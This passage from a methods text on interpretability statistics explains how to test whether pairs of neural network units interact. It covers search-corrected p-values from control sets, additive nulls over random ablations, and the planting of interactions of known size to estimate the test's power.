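Suppose the reported pair has a standardized contrast of 4.6, and the largest contrast is at least 4.6 in 13 of 199 control sets. The p-value is (13 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.07, so the pair is no longer significant at the 5% level, even if none of its own 999 matched controls has a contrast close to 4.6.

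This step is still needed when the winning pair is tested on new inputs. That test shows whether the pair's contrast was large only because of the inputs that happened to be chosen. But pairs also differ in their true contrasts, so the largest of 19,900 will probably remain large on new inputs. Such a result would show that the contrast is a stable property of the network, but not that the pair stands out more than the winner of any search of this size would.

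The full procedure requires about four million joint ablations per input across the original set and the 199 control sets. With 20 units, each set has only 190 pairs, and the total falls to 38,000. A researcher who can name the pair in advance does not need to search.

Some of the earlier controls can repeat a search with less computation. For example, if someone reports the accuracy of BERT's best layer, they can compare it with the accuracy of each random network's best layer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a similar rule to test whether any unit was more active on answers full of philosophical words than on everyday tasks. They shuffled the texts between the two groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference among about 32,000 units each time. The real difference was significant with p < 0.005, about the smallest value that 200 shuffles allow. A shuffle null was appropriate here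 because the claim concerned a main effect.

Researchers can also build an additive null for a single prompt. They ablate many random subsets of the units, as Ma and colleagues did, apply the Freedman-Lane null to the outputs, and record the largest pair term in each null dataset. This requires no runs of the network beyond the ablations.

This null only measures the error from sampling subsets. With 16 units, 384 subsets and residuals with a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest of the 120 pair contrasts has to exceed about 0.36 to be significant. With 38,400 subsets, the threshold falls to about 0.036. With all 65,536 possible subsets, one can compute every average contrast exactly, so there is no need for a test. The method can establish that a pair interacts on that prompt, and comparing the pair with the matched pairs shows whether the interaction is unusual.

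### Planting an interaction

If the matched-pair test finds nothing, the interaction may be absent or the test may be too weak to detect it. Planting an interaction of known size helps distinguish these cases. Researchers can take an ordinary control pair and modify the network to add a fixed amount to the output whenever both units are active and neither is ablated, which raises the contrast on those inputs by exactly that amount. They then run the test on the altered pair and repeat the procedure with many pairs and several amounts.

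In the example with the verb forms, 24 of 999 control pairs had a contrast of at least 1.5. This fits a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.67. The 5% cutoff is then about 1.3, and the test would detect planted interactions at these rates:

| Planted interaction | Share detected |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1.5 | 61% |
| 3.0 | 99% |

A negative result would be good evidence against an added interaction of 3 but almost no evidence against one of 0.5. Using more inputs would reduce the spread of 0.67 only to the extent that it comes from noise rather than from real differences between the control pairs.

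Adding the amount directly to the output makes the task easier than for a natural interaction, because no later layer can weaken it. For a more realistic test, one can plant the interaction in a middle layer, much as Liu and Chen planted extra pathways in language models. A ReLU unit would respond only to both SAE units together if its threshold were higher than either could reach alone. Later layers may shrink or reverse the planted signal, so one has to measure the size of the interaction by the actual change in the contrast at the output.

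The planted pairs should also cover the range of co-activation rates among the claimed pairs. If an interaction of 3 occurs on only 10% of the inputs, its average is 0.3, which this test would nearly always miss. Averaging only over inputs where both units fire restores the 3, but the control pairs should then be scored the same way.
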